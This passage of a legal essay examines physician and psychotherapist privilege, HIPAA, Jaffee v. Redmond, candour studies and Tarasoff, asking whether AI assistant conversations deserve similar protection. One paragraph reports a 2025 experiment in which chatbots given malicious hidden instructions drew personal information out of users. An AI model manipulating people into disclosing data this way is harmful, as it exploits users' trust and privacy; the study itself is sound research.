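The Illinois judge rejected the narrow rule because under it a plaintiff could hire a new expert and stop the defence from asking what she had told her own therapist. A Massachusetts judge had adopted it because the Supreme Court had refused to make the psychotherapy privilege depend on how badly a court needed the evidence. In 2004 most decisions followed the broad or the in-between rule. The narrow rule seems to fit the fairness argument best when a plaintiff claims only ordinary distress, because the defence can cross-examine her about that without her therapist's records.

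Criminal cases are another large exception, which leaves patients unprotected when they have the most to lose. Nine of the early states, including California, applied the privilege only in civil cases. Some states made doctors testify about patients who had asked for an abortion, which was then a crime, and in 1905 New York required disclosure when someone was suspected of a crime against a child under sixteen. Legislatures did not want medical secrecy to shield criminals. In response, Daniel Brower, a Chicago professor of mental diseases, argued in 1896 that states with a medical privilege convicted criminals just as well as states without one.

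A dispute over a will often depends on whether the person who made it was of sound mind, and by then nobody can examine that person. The doctor may be the best witness, and it is hard to know whether the patient would have objected. New York therefore let a relative consent to the doctor testifying about a dead patient's condition, but not to the doctor disclosing confidential communications or facts that would disgrace the patient's memory. Wisconsin's highest court instead held that only the patient could waive the privilege, so the patient's death barred the doctor's testimony "forever".

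Workers' compensation claims raise the same fairness problem as injury lawsuits. The employer or its insurer has to know what the injury is and whether work caused it, and compensation laws commonly give them access to the relevant medical records. These systems are supposed to pay injured workers quickly, which would be difficult if the two sides had to fight over privilege first.

Reporting laws apply even when there is no lawsuit. Most states require doctors to tell the police about gunshot wounds, and health authorities about certain infectious diseases. The police may need to find whoever fired the gun, and health officials may need to warn people the patient has infected. Edmund Morgan, an evidence scholar, argued in 1942 that such reports undermined the case for a privilege, because patients would mind a public record more than the small chance of disclosure at a trial. But a health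 department can keep its records confidential, and a patient might accept a report to a health official while still dreading disclosure in court in front of a spouse.

### Why federal law has no doctor's privilege

The draft federal rules of 1972 protected communications with psychotherapists but had no general privilege for doctors. The drafting committee wrote in its notes that the states had needed so many exceptions to serve the public interest and prevent fraud that little of the privilege remained. *Physician-Patient Privilege*, a legal reference text, gives another reason: patients would tell doctors what the doctors needed to know even without a privilege.

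Many lawyers objected to the omission, including Black (1975) in *The Marital and Physician Privileges*, a letter to a congressman. Rule 501 still allowed federal courts to create a doctor's privilege, but none has done so in recent decades. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a doctor can often treat a physical illness from an examination, test results and "objective information supplied by the patient", whereas therapy depends on the patient's willingness to talk about feelings and fears.

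Broun finds this distinction unconvincing. After a shooting, a police officer might see an ordinary doctor about back pain. The doctor may well ask about stress, and the officer may hesitate to answer for the same reason she would with a therapist. The Supreme Court also relied on agreement among the states, and nearly as many states had a general doctor's privilege as had one for social workers, whom the Court did protect. Broun would extend the federal privilege to communications with doctors, but admits this would affect relatively few cases.

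Forty-one state legislatures have given patients a privilege for what they tell their doctors, but the exceptions differ so widely that the argument from the states is weaker than it looks. Federal judges also follow state privilege law in some civil cases, so the same medical file can be privileged in a federal lawsuit over a car crash and unprotected in a federal fraud prosecution.

### Would patients talk anyway?

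The main objection to the doctor's privilege, made by Wigmore, is that sick people would talk to their doctors without it. He asked sarcastically whether, after New York passed its statute, "the floodgates of patronage were let open upon the medical profession". He thought the privilege met only the third of his four conditions, that the community should foster the relationship. He argued that most patients talked freely about their ailments to other people. He estimated that 99 percent of the cases in which someone invoked the privilege concerned life insurance, personal injuries or wills, where the doctor's evidence mattered most.

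Wigmore also explained that lawyers were different because, without a privilege, they would routinely become informers for the other side, while doctors would only rarely have to testify. Morgan added that even with a medical privilege, the other side could still make patients testify about their own symptoms.

Wigmore gave no data, and he conceded that patients did want secrecy about venereal disease and abortion, but he thought courts particularly needed the evidence in those cases. John Braxton Hicks, a London obstetrician, had to testify in a divorce case about a husband who had consulted him a year earlier, fearing that he had infected his pregnant wife with gonorrhoea. A husband who knew that his doctor could be made to testify might have stayed away, and his wife might have gone untreated. The British government evidently took this risk seriously, because it promised confidentiality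 at the venereal disease clinics it set up in 1916. The promise did not bind the courts, and judges made clinic doctors testify in divorce cases in 1920 and 1921.

People with a broken leg or a high fever would probably see a doctor even without the privilege, despite the commissioners' claim that people would avoid doctors altogether. More plausibly, patients would come but leave out something embarrassing, such as drinking or an affair. Someone who is only slightly worried can hold back more easily than someone in severe pain, who has a strong reason to tell the doctor everything. So the critics are likely right about most visits but wrong about some in which secrecy matters to the patient. Wigmore and his opponents relied on their own impressions, though researchers have since run experiments on secrecy and candour.

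A dignitary theorist can accept everything the critics say about patients' behaviour and still defend the privilege. If a woman with a lump in her breast would see a doctor with or without a privilege, she would do so because she badly needs help, not because she has agreed to let a court hear about it. The utilitarian view has the uncomfortable result that people who have no choice but to speak have the weakest claim to protection, because a privilege would not change what they say. In 1890 Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a right "to be let alone", and wrote that invasions of privacy could hurt people more than bodily injury. Their main target was the press, and they did not directly discuss patients' secrets, but Maehle thinks their article reflected a climate favourable to medical secrecy.

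The dignitary reply has limits too. It is strong for an abortion or a mental illness but weak for a sprained elbow that the patient has already told coworkers about. It also does not defeat the patient-litigant exception, since a patient who falsely accuses a defendant of causing an injury wrongs that defendant too. But it gives courts a reason to require no more of the medical record than they need to test the claim.

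### What HIPAA protects

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) mainly sets confidentiality rules for health-care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Privilege* explains that HIPAA permits them to disclose records under a court order or a qualifying subpoena. Many Americans assume instead that the law keeps their medical records out of court. Without a court order, a lawyer's subpoena generally qualifies if the lawyer shows reasonable efforts to notify the patient or to obtain an order limiting how the records may be used. A hospital that hands over records in this way has not violated HIPAA, although the patient may still have a privilege under state law.

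HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which are a therapist's own notes about a session, kept apart from the rest of the medical record. Providers need the patient's consent to disclose them, except where another law requires disclosure. A stored exchange of messages may not count as psychotherapy notes, because it is the conversation itself and not a therapist's notes about it.

HIPAA also does not stop a court from ordering patients to produce copies in their own possession, and it normally does not apply to a company that offers a general-purpose AI assistant to the public. Someone who types the same symptoms into a hospital's website and into a chatbot may have HIPAA's protection only for the hospital's record. Once a company has removed names and other identifying details from health records, it can generally share or sell what is left.

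### The therapy transcripts

A recent employment case shows how these rules work together. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace Therapy App Sessions Exposed in Court* describes Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner who lost her job at the health-care company AdventHealth in 2021, when she was nearly nine months pregnant. She began using Talkspace, an app for messaging a human therapist that AdventHealth provided as a benefit. Kamrass wrote to her therapist about her marriage, finances and self-esteem.

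She then sued AdventHealth for pregnancy discrimination, and the therapist agreed to testify for her. AdventHealth's lawyers subpoenaed her Talkspace records and obtained a transcript of everything she had typed to the therapist. AdventHealth said it had let her go because it was closing a facility for financial reasons. A federal judge ruled for AdventHealth, finding too little support for her discrimination claim, so the transcript may not have changed the result.

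Kamrass would probably have lost the privilege under any of Broun's three rules, because she planned to use her therapist as a witness. If she had sued without the therapist's testimony and claimed only ordinary distress, the in-between and narrow rules might have protected the messages.

Talkspace's chief legal officer told Proof News that the company had not produced the transcripts and that only Kamrass could have disclosed them at the time. Annie Gilbertson, who reported the story, compared this to a bank account in an interview with Hepburn (*What's Happening With All Your Therapy App Messages?*). A lawyer who wants someone's credit-card records does not have to subpoena the bank, because a court can require the customer to log in and download them. So even a provider that resists every subpoena cannot protect users who can still open their old messages.

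### When every word is stored

The patient-litigant exception developed when the other side could get a doctor's recollections and some brief notes. Therapists told Gilbertson that a progress note might be just a few sentences, saying, for example, that they had worked on coping skills. Lawyers who had the whole conversation questioned Kamrass's therapist for a full day, and she said she was shocked by how much they knew.

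This happened without any change to the exception itself. A plaintiff who claims distress has always had to let the defence look for other causes, such as a failing marriage. From a few lines of notes, the defence might learn only that the patient had mentioned her marriage, but from a transcript it can quote what she said about her husband on a particular night, and look for a message in which she described her job differently than she did in court. Some of that may help the jury, but some will only embarrass her, and the prospect of embarrassment may deter other people with good claims from suing.

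A full record can also help the plaintiff. Messages written on the day she lost her job may be better evidence of distress than her testimony two years later, and a therapist's short summary can be misleading. But the defence may get years of unrelated conversation along with the relevant part.

Chat logs make this worse because someone suing over a workplace injury may have asked the same assistant about back exercises, a custody dispute and how to hide a drinking problem. If a legislature created a privilege for such conversations, defendants would have a strong case for an exception like the patient-litigant one, because a user who claims that an accident caused memory loss should not be able to hide a message describing the same problem a month before the accident.

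A statute could still confine the exception to the condition the user has put in issue and to a reasonable period. A California court drew a similar line in a case that Broun describes. A police officer who had shot someone testified that trauma had distorted his perception of the event, and the court held that he had lost the privilege only for what he told his therapist about that distortion. In another case, a judge arranged to read a crime victim's psychiatric records privately before deciding whether the defence could have them. Private review would take much longer with thousands of chat messages, so a court might need to appoint someone neutral to search them first.

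Users could also have their assistants routinely delete old conversations, though the assistants would then forget things users want them to remember. But a user who deletes damaging messages once a lawsuit is likely may face penalties for destroying evidence.

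## The therapist's notes: Jaffee v. Redmond (1996) and the evidence on candour

The federal privilege that Jennifer Kamrass probably gave up by planning to call her therapist as a witness comes from Jaffee v. Redmond, a case about a police shooting. On June 27, 1991, Mary Lu Redmond, an officer in Hoffman Estates, Illinois, was the first to reach a reported fight at an apartment complex. She later testified that Ricky Allen, holding a butcher knife, chased another man out of the building, and that she shot Allen when she thought he was about to use the knife. Allen died at the scene. His relatives testified that he was unarmed and that Redmond had drawn her gun before she got out of her car.

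Allen's estate sued Redmond and the village for excessive force. Its lawyers learned that after the shooting she had gone to about fifty counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker whom the village employed. They wanted Beyer's notes to use in cross-examining Redmond. The trial judge ordered Beyer and Redmond to disclose the notes' contents, but neither fully complied, and on the witness stand both refused to answer some questions or said they could not remember. The judge then told the jury that the refusal had no "legal justification" and that they could presume the notes would have hurt Redmond's case. The jury awarded the estate $45,000 on the federal claim and $500,000 under state law.

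A federal appeals court threw out the verdict. It recognised a qualified privilege for psychotherapy and thought Redmond should win because many people had seen the shooting and she had a strong interest in privacy. In 1996 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that result by seven votes to two, but refused to let judges weigh the privilege case by case. The notes may have contained an admission that Redmond fired too soon, or only what she had already told the jury.

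### Evidence that would never have existed

Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, began with the contrast between therapy and physical medicine that Broun later criticised. He thought patients might not talk freely if there was any chance that others would hear. He also argued that the privilege benefits the public, and used Redmond as the example. If police officers can't get confidential help after a traumatic event, some good ones will resign and some who need treatment will stay on patrol without it.

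Stevens then considered what evidence the courts would lose under a privilege. Without one, he wrote, much of the evidence that people like Allen's family want "is unlikely to come into being". This is the utilitarian rationale applied to therapy. If Redmond would have admitted a mistake to Beyer only in confidence, the privilege deprives Allen's family of no evidence, and Redmond gets better treatment.

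But if Redmond would have told Beyer everything anyway, the family loses real evidence, so it matters a great deal how many patients would speak just as freely without the privilege. Stevens gave no figures, and referred readers to the studies cited in briefs from the psychiatrists' and psychologists' associations.

The majority also relied on the fact that all fifty states and the District of Columbia had enacted some version of the privilege. It reasoned that a state's promise of secrecy would do little to reassure a patient who knew that a federal court could ignore it. Redmond's case was an example, since an Illinois court would have upheld her privilege at least against the state-law claim.

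Finally, Stevens rejected case-by-case weighing for the reason the Court had given in *Upjohn*, that people need to know in advance whether they are protected. The article *Compelled to Testify* describes a Maine statute that allows such weighing. Enacted in 1977, it gives social workers a conditional privilege that a court can set aside in the interest of justice. A careful social worker there could therefore tell clients only that a judge might protect them.

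But the majority did not give patients much certainty either. It declined to define the privilege in detail and expected an exception for serious threats of violence. Poulin, in *The Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege After Jaffee v. Redmond*, criticises the justices for leaving the lower courts to work out the boundaries case by case. A patient in 1996 could know that no federal judge would weigh her privacy against an opponent's needs, but she could not know whether she would lose the privilege by claiming damages for distress. Federal judges still disagreed about that eight years later, as Broun's three rules show.

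### Social workers, and people who cannot afford a therapist

The draft federal code of the 1970s had covered only therapy by doctors and psychologists. Stevens extended the privilege to licensed social workers, partly because their clients "often include the poor and those of modest means". He agreed with the appeals court that protecting patients of expensive therapists but not those of more accessible ones "serves no discernible public purpose".

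Many people describe panic attacks to an AI assistant because they can't afford a therapist or can't get an appointment. They may need secrecy as much as Beyer's clients did, so they are a good example of Wexler's point about wealth and secrecy.

Stevens's argument does not quite extend to AI assistants. He first found that social workers were providing a lot of psychotherapy, and then concluded that the price should not determine the protection. He did not hold that people who can't afford a privileged confidant are entitled to a privilege with whomever they can afford. Anyone extending the argument to assistants would have to show that they provide the same kind of service, which may be true of some conversations but not of most of what people ask an assistant.

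The majority also noted that only twelve states regulated social workers in 1972, when the drafters left them out of the proposed federal privilege, while all fifty did by 1996. Most states had also given them some kind of privilege before the federal courts did. By analogy, a legislature might set standards for AI counselling services and grant a privilege only to those that meet them, perhaps with a licensed clinician in charge. This would not protect people who confide the same things to an ordinary chatbot, and they may well be the poorest. But it would not encourage people to confide in a service that nobody has checked.

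### Scalia's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the majority had described the benefit of the privilege but not the "occasional injustice" it would cause. Excluding a confession because the police broke the rules hurts the state, but excluding a therapist's notes is more likely to hurt a person with a valid claim or, worse, a valid defence. If Redmond had told Beyer that Allen was unarmed, the court, by applying the privilege, would itself have contributed to the wrong done to Allen's family.

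Scalia also did not think therapy was important enough to mental health to justify the privilege. For most of history, people had talked through their troubles with parents, siblings, friends and bartenders. He supposed that the average citizen would sooner give up a psychotherapist than a mother's advice, and he pointed out that there was no mother-child privilege.

He next objected to the argument about unspoken evidence. Psychotherapy had become a thriving practice before the privilege existed, and he asked, "Were the patients paying money to lie to their analysts all those years?" He doubted that most patients think about lawsuits, and pointed out that nobody could estimate how much a privilege would reassure them until the Court decided what the exceptions were. In Delaware and Idaho, for instance, the social worker's privilege did not cover information about any "harmful act". A patient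 who knew about that exception might be no more candid than one with no privilege.

Scalia was not sure it would be unacceptable if some patients did keep quiet. An officer who had shot someone without reason would have the right not to say so at her own criminal trial. But he saw no reason to let her deny it in court and also get the psychological benefit of admitting it to a therapist.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist joined only the part of the dissent about social workers. Scalia complained that the majority had asked whether there should be a "psychotherapist privilege" and then treated social workers as a detail, although Beyer was one. He questioned whether their training was comparable to a psychologist's. He also argued that because they do many things besides therapy, such as arranging welfare benefits, a conscientious social worker would have to keep telling the client which parts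 of the conversation were privileged. By his count, ten states gave social workers no effective privilege, and the rest disagreed widely about exceptions. He concluded that Congress should decide. He added that the Court had received fourteen outside briefs supporting the privilege, mostly from professional associations, and none for Allen's family, because no organised group lobbies for the truth in federal courts.

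Some of this is persuasive. The majority assumed the most important fact in its argument, and people who want to exclude relevant evidence should have to prove their case. *The Privilege Study* (Shuman and Weiner, 1982) had already pointed out that psychotherapists in Britain and most of Canada had managed without a privilege.

The argument about the guilty officer is weaker, for much the same reason that Bentham's was. People in therapy often blame themselves for things that were not their fault. An officer who fired lawfully may tell her therapist that she feels like a murderer, and the other side's lawyer would want to read that sentence to a jury. The fact that mothers have no privilege also proves less than Scalia thought, since Krattenmaker would have said that the law should protect them too. But anyone who wants a privilege for AI assistants has to answer Scalia's comparison, because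 people now have many of the conversations with assistants that he expected them to have with mothers and bartenders.

### Canada's partial privilege

Eight months after *Jaffee*, the Supreme Court of Canada took a different approach in *A.M. v. Ryan* (1997). A woman known as A.M. was seventeen when she was a patient of the psychiatrist Clive Ryan. According to *Case Comment*, an article about the decision, she sued him for sexual assault and gross indecency during her treatment in 1971 and 1972. By then another psychiatrist, Kathleen Parfitt, was treating her for the harm she said he had caused. Ryan demanded Parfitt's records, arguing that they might show other causes for some of A.M.'s problems.

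The judges applied Wigmore's conditions and found that the first three were satisfied. On the fourth, they refused to accept "occasional injustice" for the sake of a privilege. With one judge dissenting, they approved what they called a partial privilege. Parfitt had to hand over her letters and her notes of what A.M. had told her, but not the personal notes she had made to help with diagnosis. The court limited who could see and copy the documents. The majority explained that in other cases a judge could release only some documents or edit out what was not essential.

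Stevens would have objected that A.M. could not have known any of this when she was talking to Parfitt. Parfitt explained the problem while the case was still on appeal, in an interview for a Canadian article also titled *Physician-Patient Privilege*. She told patients that "if we are going to court then we cannot do therapy", because healing required confidentiality. The same article quotes a prosecutor, Miriam Bloomenfeld, who thought therapy records were an unreliable basis for reconstructing an offence and said their unreliability made them attractive to lawyers trying to discredit a witness.

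Yet the American rule would probably have protected A.M. less. She was claiming damages for psychological harm, so under the broad version of the patient-litigant exception she would have lost the privilege over that harm entirely. An absolute privilege with wide exceptions can protect a plaintiff less than a qualified one that a judge applies carefully. The American rule gives more protection to someone in Redmond's position, who was defending herself and had not made her mental health an issue. A Canadian judge might have read Beyer's notes and given the family's lawyers only the passages about the shooting.

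For chat logs, the Canadian method has the same advantage and drawback as the private review of psychiatric records described earlier. But if the purpose is to make people candid, it has the defect that Parfitt described, unless people ignore the law when they decide what to say.

### The Texas study

Shuman and Weiner, a lawyer and a psychiatrist, tried to find out whether privilege affects how candid patients are with their therapists. They studied Texas, which adopted its first psychotherapy privilege in 1979. They gave questionnaires to psychiatrists, patients and members of the public in Dallas, interviewed judges, and compared insurance claims before and after the change.

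The public sample was 121 evening-class students with a median age of 24. A questionnaire asked them three times whether they would discuss each of eight subjects, such as theft and sexual fantasies, with a therapist. The first time, it did not mention the law, and an average of 79 percent said they would reveal a subject. The average was 76 percent when the students were next told to assume that a privilege applied, and 53 percent when they were finally told to assume that a court could force the therapist to testify.

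| Subject | Would reveal it with a privilege | Would reveal it without one |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 86% | 49% |
| Failure at work | 84% | 48% |
| Physical violence | 83% | 57% |
| Theft | 77% | 57% |
| Cheating on income tax | 76% | 59% |
| Other sexual acts | 70% | 54% |
| Sexual fantasies | 67% | 55% |
| Masturbation | 61% | 51% |

Shuman and Weiner observed that the biggest drops were for topics with legal consequences. That fits speeding and violence, but not failure at work, which fell by 36 points though it is not a crime. Perhaps the students were thinking of employers, or just didn't want anyone repeating what they had said.

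If these answers are accurate, people without a privilege would still say about 70 percent of what they would say with one. Most of the evidence that Stevens thought would never exist without a privilege would therefore exist. The loss would be larger for the subjects that matter most in court, such as speeding, where people would withhold more than two-fifths of their admissions.

But the 53 percent is probably too low. The last question asked whether the lack of a privilege would "affect" the students' discussion of each subject, not whether they would reveal it. Someone who would still mention a theft, but more carefully, could reasonably answer yes. The same people also answered all three questions in the same order, so they could see what the researchers were interested in.

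The first two averages are more surprising. Telling people about a privilege did not make them more willing to talk. Only 26 percent knew that Texas had such a law, and only 22 percent had considered that a lawyer might ask about their conversations at a trial. Most likely, people expect a therapist to keep quiet and do not ask what that expectation is based on.

The patients' answers support this. Psychiatrists gave out 160 questionnaires, and 79 patients returned them. Of these, 54 percent had considered confidentiality when they first thought about therapy. But 96 percent relied on the psychiatrist's ethics to keep their secrets, and only 12 percent relied on a law. Just 8 percent would have sought treatment earlier if they had known about a privilege. About 40 percent had withheld something, even though half of them had been in therapy for three years or more. Most of what they withheld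 was about sex, and hardly any was about crimes. The researchers concluded that patients were mainly afraid of what the therapist would think of them, which no privilege can change.

Even the professionals knew little about the statute. Of the 84 psychiatrists who replied, 55 percent did not know it existed, and one criminal judge read it for the first time during the interview. Nearly half the psychiatrists had been asked to disclose a patient's confidences in court, but only about one in six had been required to do so. The insurer Blue Cross/Blue Shield of Texas paid for 10,174 first psychiatric interviews in 1976 and 9,682 in 1980, the first full year of the privilege, so there was no rush of patients who had been waiting for legal protection.

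Shuman and Weiner concluded that both sides had exaggerated the privilege's effects. It mattered to only a few patients, and it regularly kept evidence out only in disputes within families, where judges disagreed about whether they needed that evidence.

Bruce Winick, a law professor at the University of Miami, thought this was too easy on the opponents of the privilege. Winick (1996), in *The Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*, published while *Jaffee* was pending, criticised the small samples, the low response rates and the fact that psychiatrists had picked which patients to ask. His main objection was to the inference. People who have never heard of a law do not act on it, but they might if they heard on the evening news that the Supreme Court had ruled that therapists had to testify. Therapists would also have an ethical duty to warn new patients. Winick argued that the 53 percent would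 then be the relevant figure.

The same researchers later surveyed South Carolina and West Virginia, then the only states without a privilege, and found that 41 percent of patients there believed they had one. A third study compared Ontario, which had no privilege, with Quebec, which did, and found similar confusion. These results do not show whether patients in states without a privilege talk freely because the law does not matter to them or because they wrongly believe they have one.

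Refusing a privilege may therefore affect candour more than granting one. Granting a privilege that people already assume they have would change little, but a well-publicised refusal could make many of them more guarded. Nobody could test this after *Jaffee*, because the Supreme Court granted the privilege.

### Promises of secrecy

A survey in which the same people answer every version of a question can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of being asked repeatedly. In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 562 students at three suburban California high schools to hear one of three recordings of a visit to a doctor. The doctor promised to keep everything confidential in one version, promised confidentiality with some exceptions in another, and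 did not mention confidentiality in the third. The students then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell that doctor.

Without a promise, 39 percent of students were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 46.5 percent of those given either kind of promise. The promises had a larger effect on whether students would come back, raising the share who would from 53 to 67 percent.

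The effects are real but modest. Among the students who would talk after hearing a promise, about one in six would not have talked without it. If a privilege worked equally well, it would hide about five admissions that people would have made anyway for each new one it produced. The promise also came from a doctor rather than a statute, and teenagers probably worry more about their parents finding out than about a subpoena, so the trial is better evidence for a duty of confidentiality than for a privilege.

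It also shows that telling patients about the exceptions may make some less willing to return. Seventy-two percent of the students who heard the unconditional promise would return, compared with 62 percent of those who heard about the exceptions and 53 percent of those whose doctor said nothing. An earlier experiment on survey questions, by Eleanor Singer, was less encouraging. As Shuman and Weiner report it, 3.1 percent of people refused to answer a question about frequent marijuana use after a promise of absolute confidentiality, 7.5 percent when the interviewer did not mention confidentiality, and 10.6 percent after a qualified promise. For some questions, a promise with exceptions may just remind people that there is something to worry about.

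Other surveys have produced much larger numbers. In one that the *Yale Law Journal* published in 1962, 71 percent of 108 members of the public said they would be less likely to talk freely to a therapist or counsellor who had to disclose confidences in court. But they learned of the danger from the question, and most people would not have considered it otherwise. After California's highest court required therapists to act on patients' threats, 79 percent of those in a Stanford survey thought that patients would hold back if they knew confidentiality was not strict, but only about a quarter had seen patients become reluctant to discuss violence after hearing about the limits.

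What people say they would do therefore shows fairly reliably that secrecy makes them more willing to talk, and it suggests which subjects they would drop first. It can't show how many people would keep quiet in real life, because a student in a classroom has nothing to confess and no pain to relieve, while a patient in the middle of a divorce has both a stronger reason to talk and more to lose.

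### Experiments with chatbots

Researchers have begun to use similar methods with chatbots. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* describes an experiment with four versions of a short text about a mental-health chatbot. One included a privacy assurance, one a warning that the chatbot was not a professional, one both and one neither. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version and asked about trust, reliance on the chatbot and willingness to seek professional help. This design can isolate the effect of a privacy assurance on attitudes, which the Texas questionnaire could not. But the participants only read about a chatbot, so even a large effect on trust would not show that they would tell it more.

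*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes another experiment, which did measure what people disclosed. Each of the 502 participants talked to one of twelve chatbots, which combined three language models with four sets of hidden instructions. The researchers counted and examined what the participants revealed. The paper reports that chatbots with malicious instructions got people to give away personal information.

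That experiment varied the chatbot's behaviour, not its privacy promises, so it does not directly test Stevens's claim. But it makes the claim harder to apply to assistants, because the utilitarian rationale for privilege depends on disclosures being useful. In *Jaffee*, more candour was good because it helped a therapist treat a patient. If a company can obtain more candour by changing a chatbot's instructions, the extra disclosure does not necessarily benefit the user, and a privilege that encouraged it might mainly help the company.

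A better experiment would use an ordinary assistant and real conversations. Researchers could show one group of users an accurate notice that a court can order the company to produce their messages, show a second group no notice, and truthfully tell a third that the company would delete everything immediately. They could then compare what the groups typed, provided the users consented and the researchers could make the comparison without keeping the messages. This would come much closer to the question than any vignette, although it would still test deletion rather than a privilege, since nobody can truthfully promise users a privilege that does not exist.

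### People who already confide in assistants

Robbins objects that users already confide in AI assistants even though no privilege protects what they say. Scalia made the same point about analysts' patients, and it is a strong objection on the utilitarian view.

It would be stronger if users knew the law. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a survey by Liu and colleagues of 846 adults in China about sharing mental-health information with an AI health service. The respondents were very concerned about privacy, but many disclosed personal information anyway, partly because it was convenient and partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the chatbot would keep it confidential. They were much less willing to let a recipient access their information if the recipient would store it or pass it on. Those who mistakenly expected secrecy were in the same position as the South Carolina patients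 who thought they had a privilege, and their disclosures do not show that secrecy is unnecessary.

Knowledge may not change behaviour much, however. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health, found that those who knew more about how companies handle data were not reliably more worried or more careful. Some did take precautions. One used Claude for nearly everything to do with mental health because of Anthropic's privacy protections, and others used temporary chats or a service that required no account.

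Some users may also rely on anonymity. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* reported a survey about sexual-health chatbots in which participants were more comfortable giving sensitive health information than identifying details. *Factors Influencing the Initiation and Continued Engagement of Digital Mental Health Tools*, a review, found privacy worries in fifteen studies, but in seven, people regarded anonymity and confidentiality as advantages of getting help online. Anonymity is a reasonable defence against gossip or a data leak but a poor one in a lawsuit, because the other side already knows who the user is.

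It is also hard to tell what people who seem open have left out. The Texas patients trusted their psychiatrists and kept seeing them for years, yet two in five were still hiding something. Users may tell an assistant some of those secrets because they do not fear its opinion of them. They may withhold others because they fear a stored record, and chat logs would not show which ones.

The evidence so far gives the utilitarian case for an AI privilege only modest support. Promises of secrecy make some people more candid, but most would talk anyway, and few think about courts when they do. That could change if chat logs become familiar evidence in divorces and criminal trials, and the drop from 76 to 53 percent may then be a better guide to people's behaviour than their openness today. The dignitary case for an AI privilege, like that for the doctor's privilege, does not depend on these numbers.

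## Warning of violence: Tarasoff (1976) and AI companies' reports to police

Twenty years before the U.S. Supreme Court gave psychotherapy a federal privilege, California's highest court ruled that therapists must sometimes act on what a patient tells them. The case arose from a 1969 killing in Berkeley.

Prosenjit Poddar, a student, was a voluntary outpatient at the University of California's Cowell Memorial Hospital. On August 20 he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but it was easy to tell that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. Moore and two psychiatrists agreed that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation. Moore told the campus police and wrote to their chief asking for help.

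Officers picked Poddar up, decided he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from Tarasoff. Moore's superior, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return the letter. He ordered the staff to destroy all copies of it and Moore's therapy notes, and not to have Poddar detained. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar persuaded her brother to share an apartment with him near her home, and on October 27, shortly after she got back, he killed her. This account comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), in which the Supreme Court of California took the facts from her parents' complaint because no trial had yet tested them.

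### The duty to protect

The parents sued the therapists, the police officers and the university. American law generally does not require people to control someone else's behaviour or to warn anyone that person might hurt. Courts make an exception when the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or with the victim. The majority held that treating a patient creates such a relationship. Courts in several states had already held doctors liable for failing to warn a patient's family about a contagious disease.

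Therapists who conclude that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person must therefore use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The duty also applies to therapists who miss a danger they should have seen under the standards of their profession. It is broader than its common name, the "duty to warn". Depending on the case, a therapist might meet it with a warning, a call to the police or some other step.

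The police officers had no such duty because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff, even though they knew why Moore was worried and had briefly held Poddar. The therapists' duty therefore came from treating the patient, not merely from knowing about the danger.

The American Psychiatric Association and other professional groups told the court that therapists cannot reliably predict violence and are wrong more often than right. The majority answered that therapists need only show the ordinary skill of their profession, and that a bad outcome does not prove negligence. In this case, Moore had predicted correctly. The majority accepted that some warnings would be unnecessary, calling this "a reasonable price to pay for the lives of possible victims". It also told therapists not to reveal threats routinely, and to protect the patient's privacy as much as they could while still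 preventing the danger.

Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had actually predicted the killing. He would not have held anyone liable for failing to predict one, because he thought such liability would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance".

### The prediction that patients would stop talking

Justice William Clark, joined by one colleague, predicted that the new duty would cause "a net increase in violence". He expected some potentially violent people to avoid therapy, and others to go but hide the thoughts they most needed to discuss. He also expected patients whose therapist had reported them to lose the trust that made treatment work.

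Clark also expected a great many reports. Therapists encourage patients to talk about violent thoughts, many do, and hardly any act on them. A therapist who is liable for failing to warn will warn people too often, or have patients committed to be safe. Clark quoted an estimate that hospitals already confined as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act.

His most striking figure came from 989 people whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. A U.S. Supreme Court decision forced their transfer to such hospitals anyway, and over the next year only seven did or threatened anything serious enough to be sent back. The psychiatrists' predictions were terrible, though perhaps not quite as bad as they look, because more than half of the group had agreed to stay on as voluntary patients, so staff were still watching and treating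 many of them.

The majority considered the forecast about patients speculative. Psychiatrists had made a similar forecast in an earlier case, and therapy in California continued much as before after the court ruled against them. Later evidence partly supports both sides. The Stanford survey and Ford's experiment, both described earlier, suggest that hearing about exceptions to confidentiality deters some patients but far from all.

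Even if Clark was right about candour, his conclusion holds only if lost treatment causes more killings than warnings prevent. Surveys of patients cannot measure either number.

### Edwards's study of homicide rates

The economist Griffin Edwards tried to measure the net effect in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). After *Tarasoff*, other states adopted their own rules at different times, some requiring therapists to act on threats and others only permitting them to. Edwards compared how homicide rates changed in states that adopted a duty with how they changed elsewhere, using a fixed-effects model to account for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes in each year. He estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5 percent.

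This is what Clark predicted, and the study has the advantage of measuring deaths rather than what people say they would do. But the estimate is suspiciously large. In a state with 400 homicides a year, it means twenty extra killings a year by people whom more confidential therapy would have stopped. Only a small share of killers were ever likely to be in therapy, so the law would have to drive away or silence surprisingly many of the most dangerous patients.

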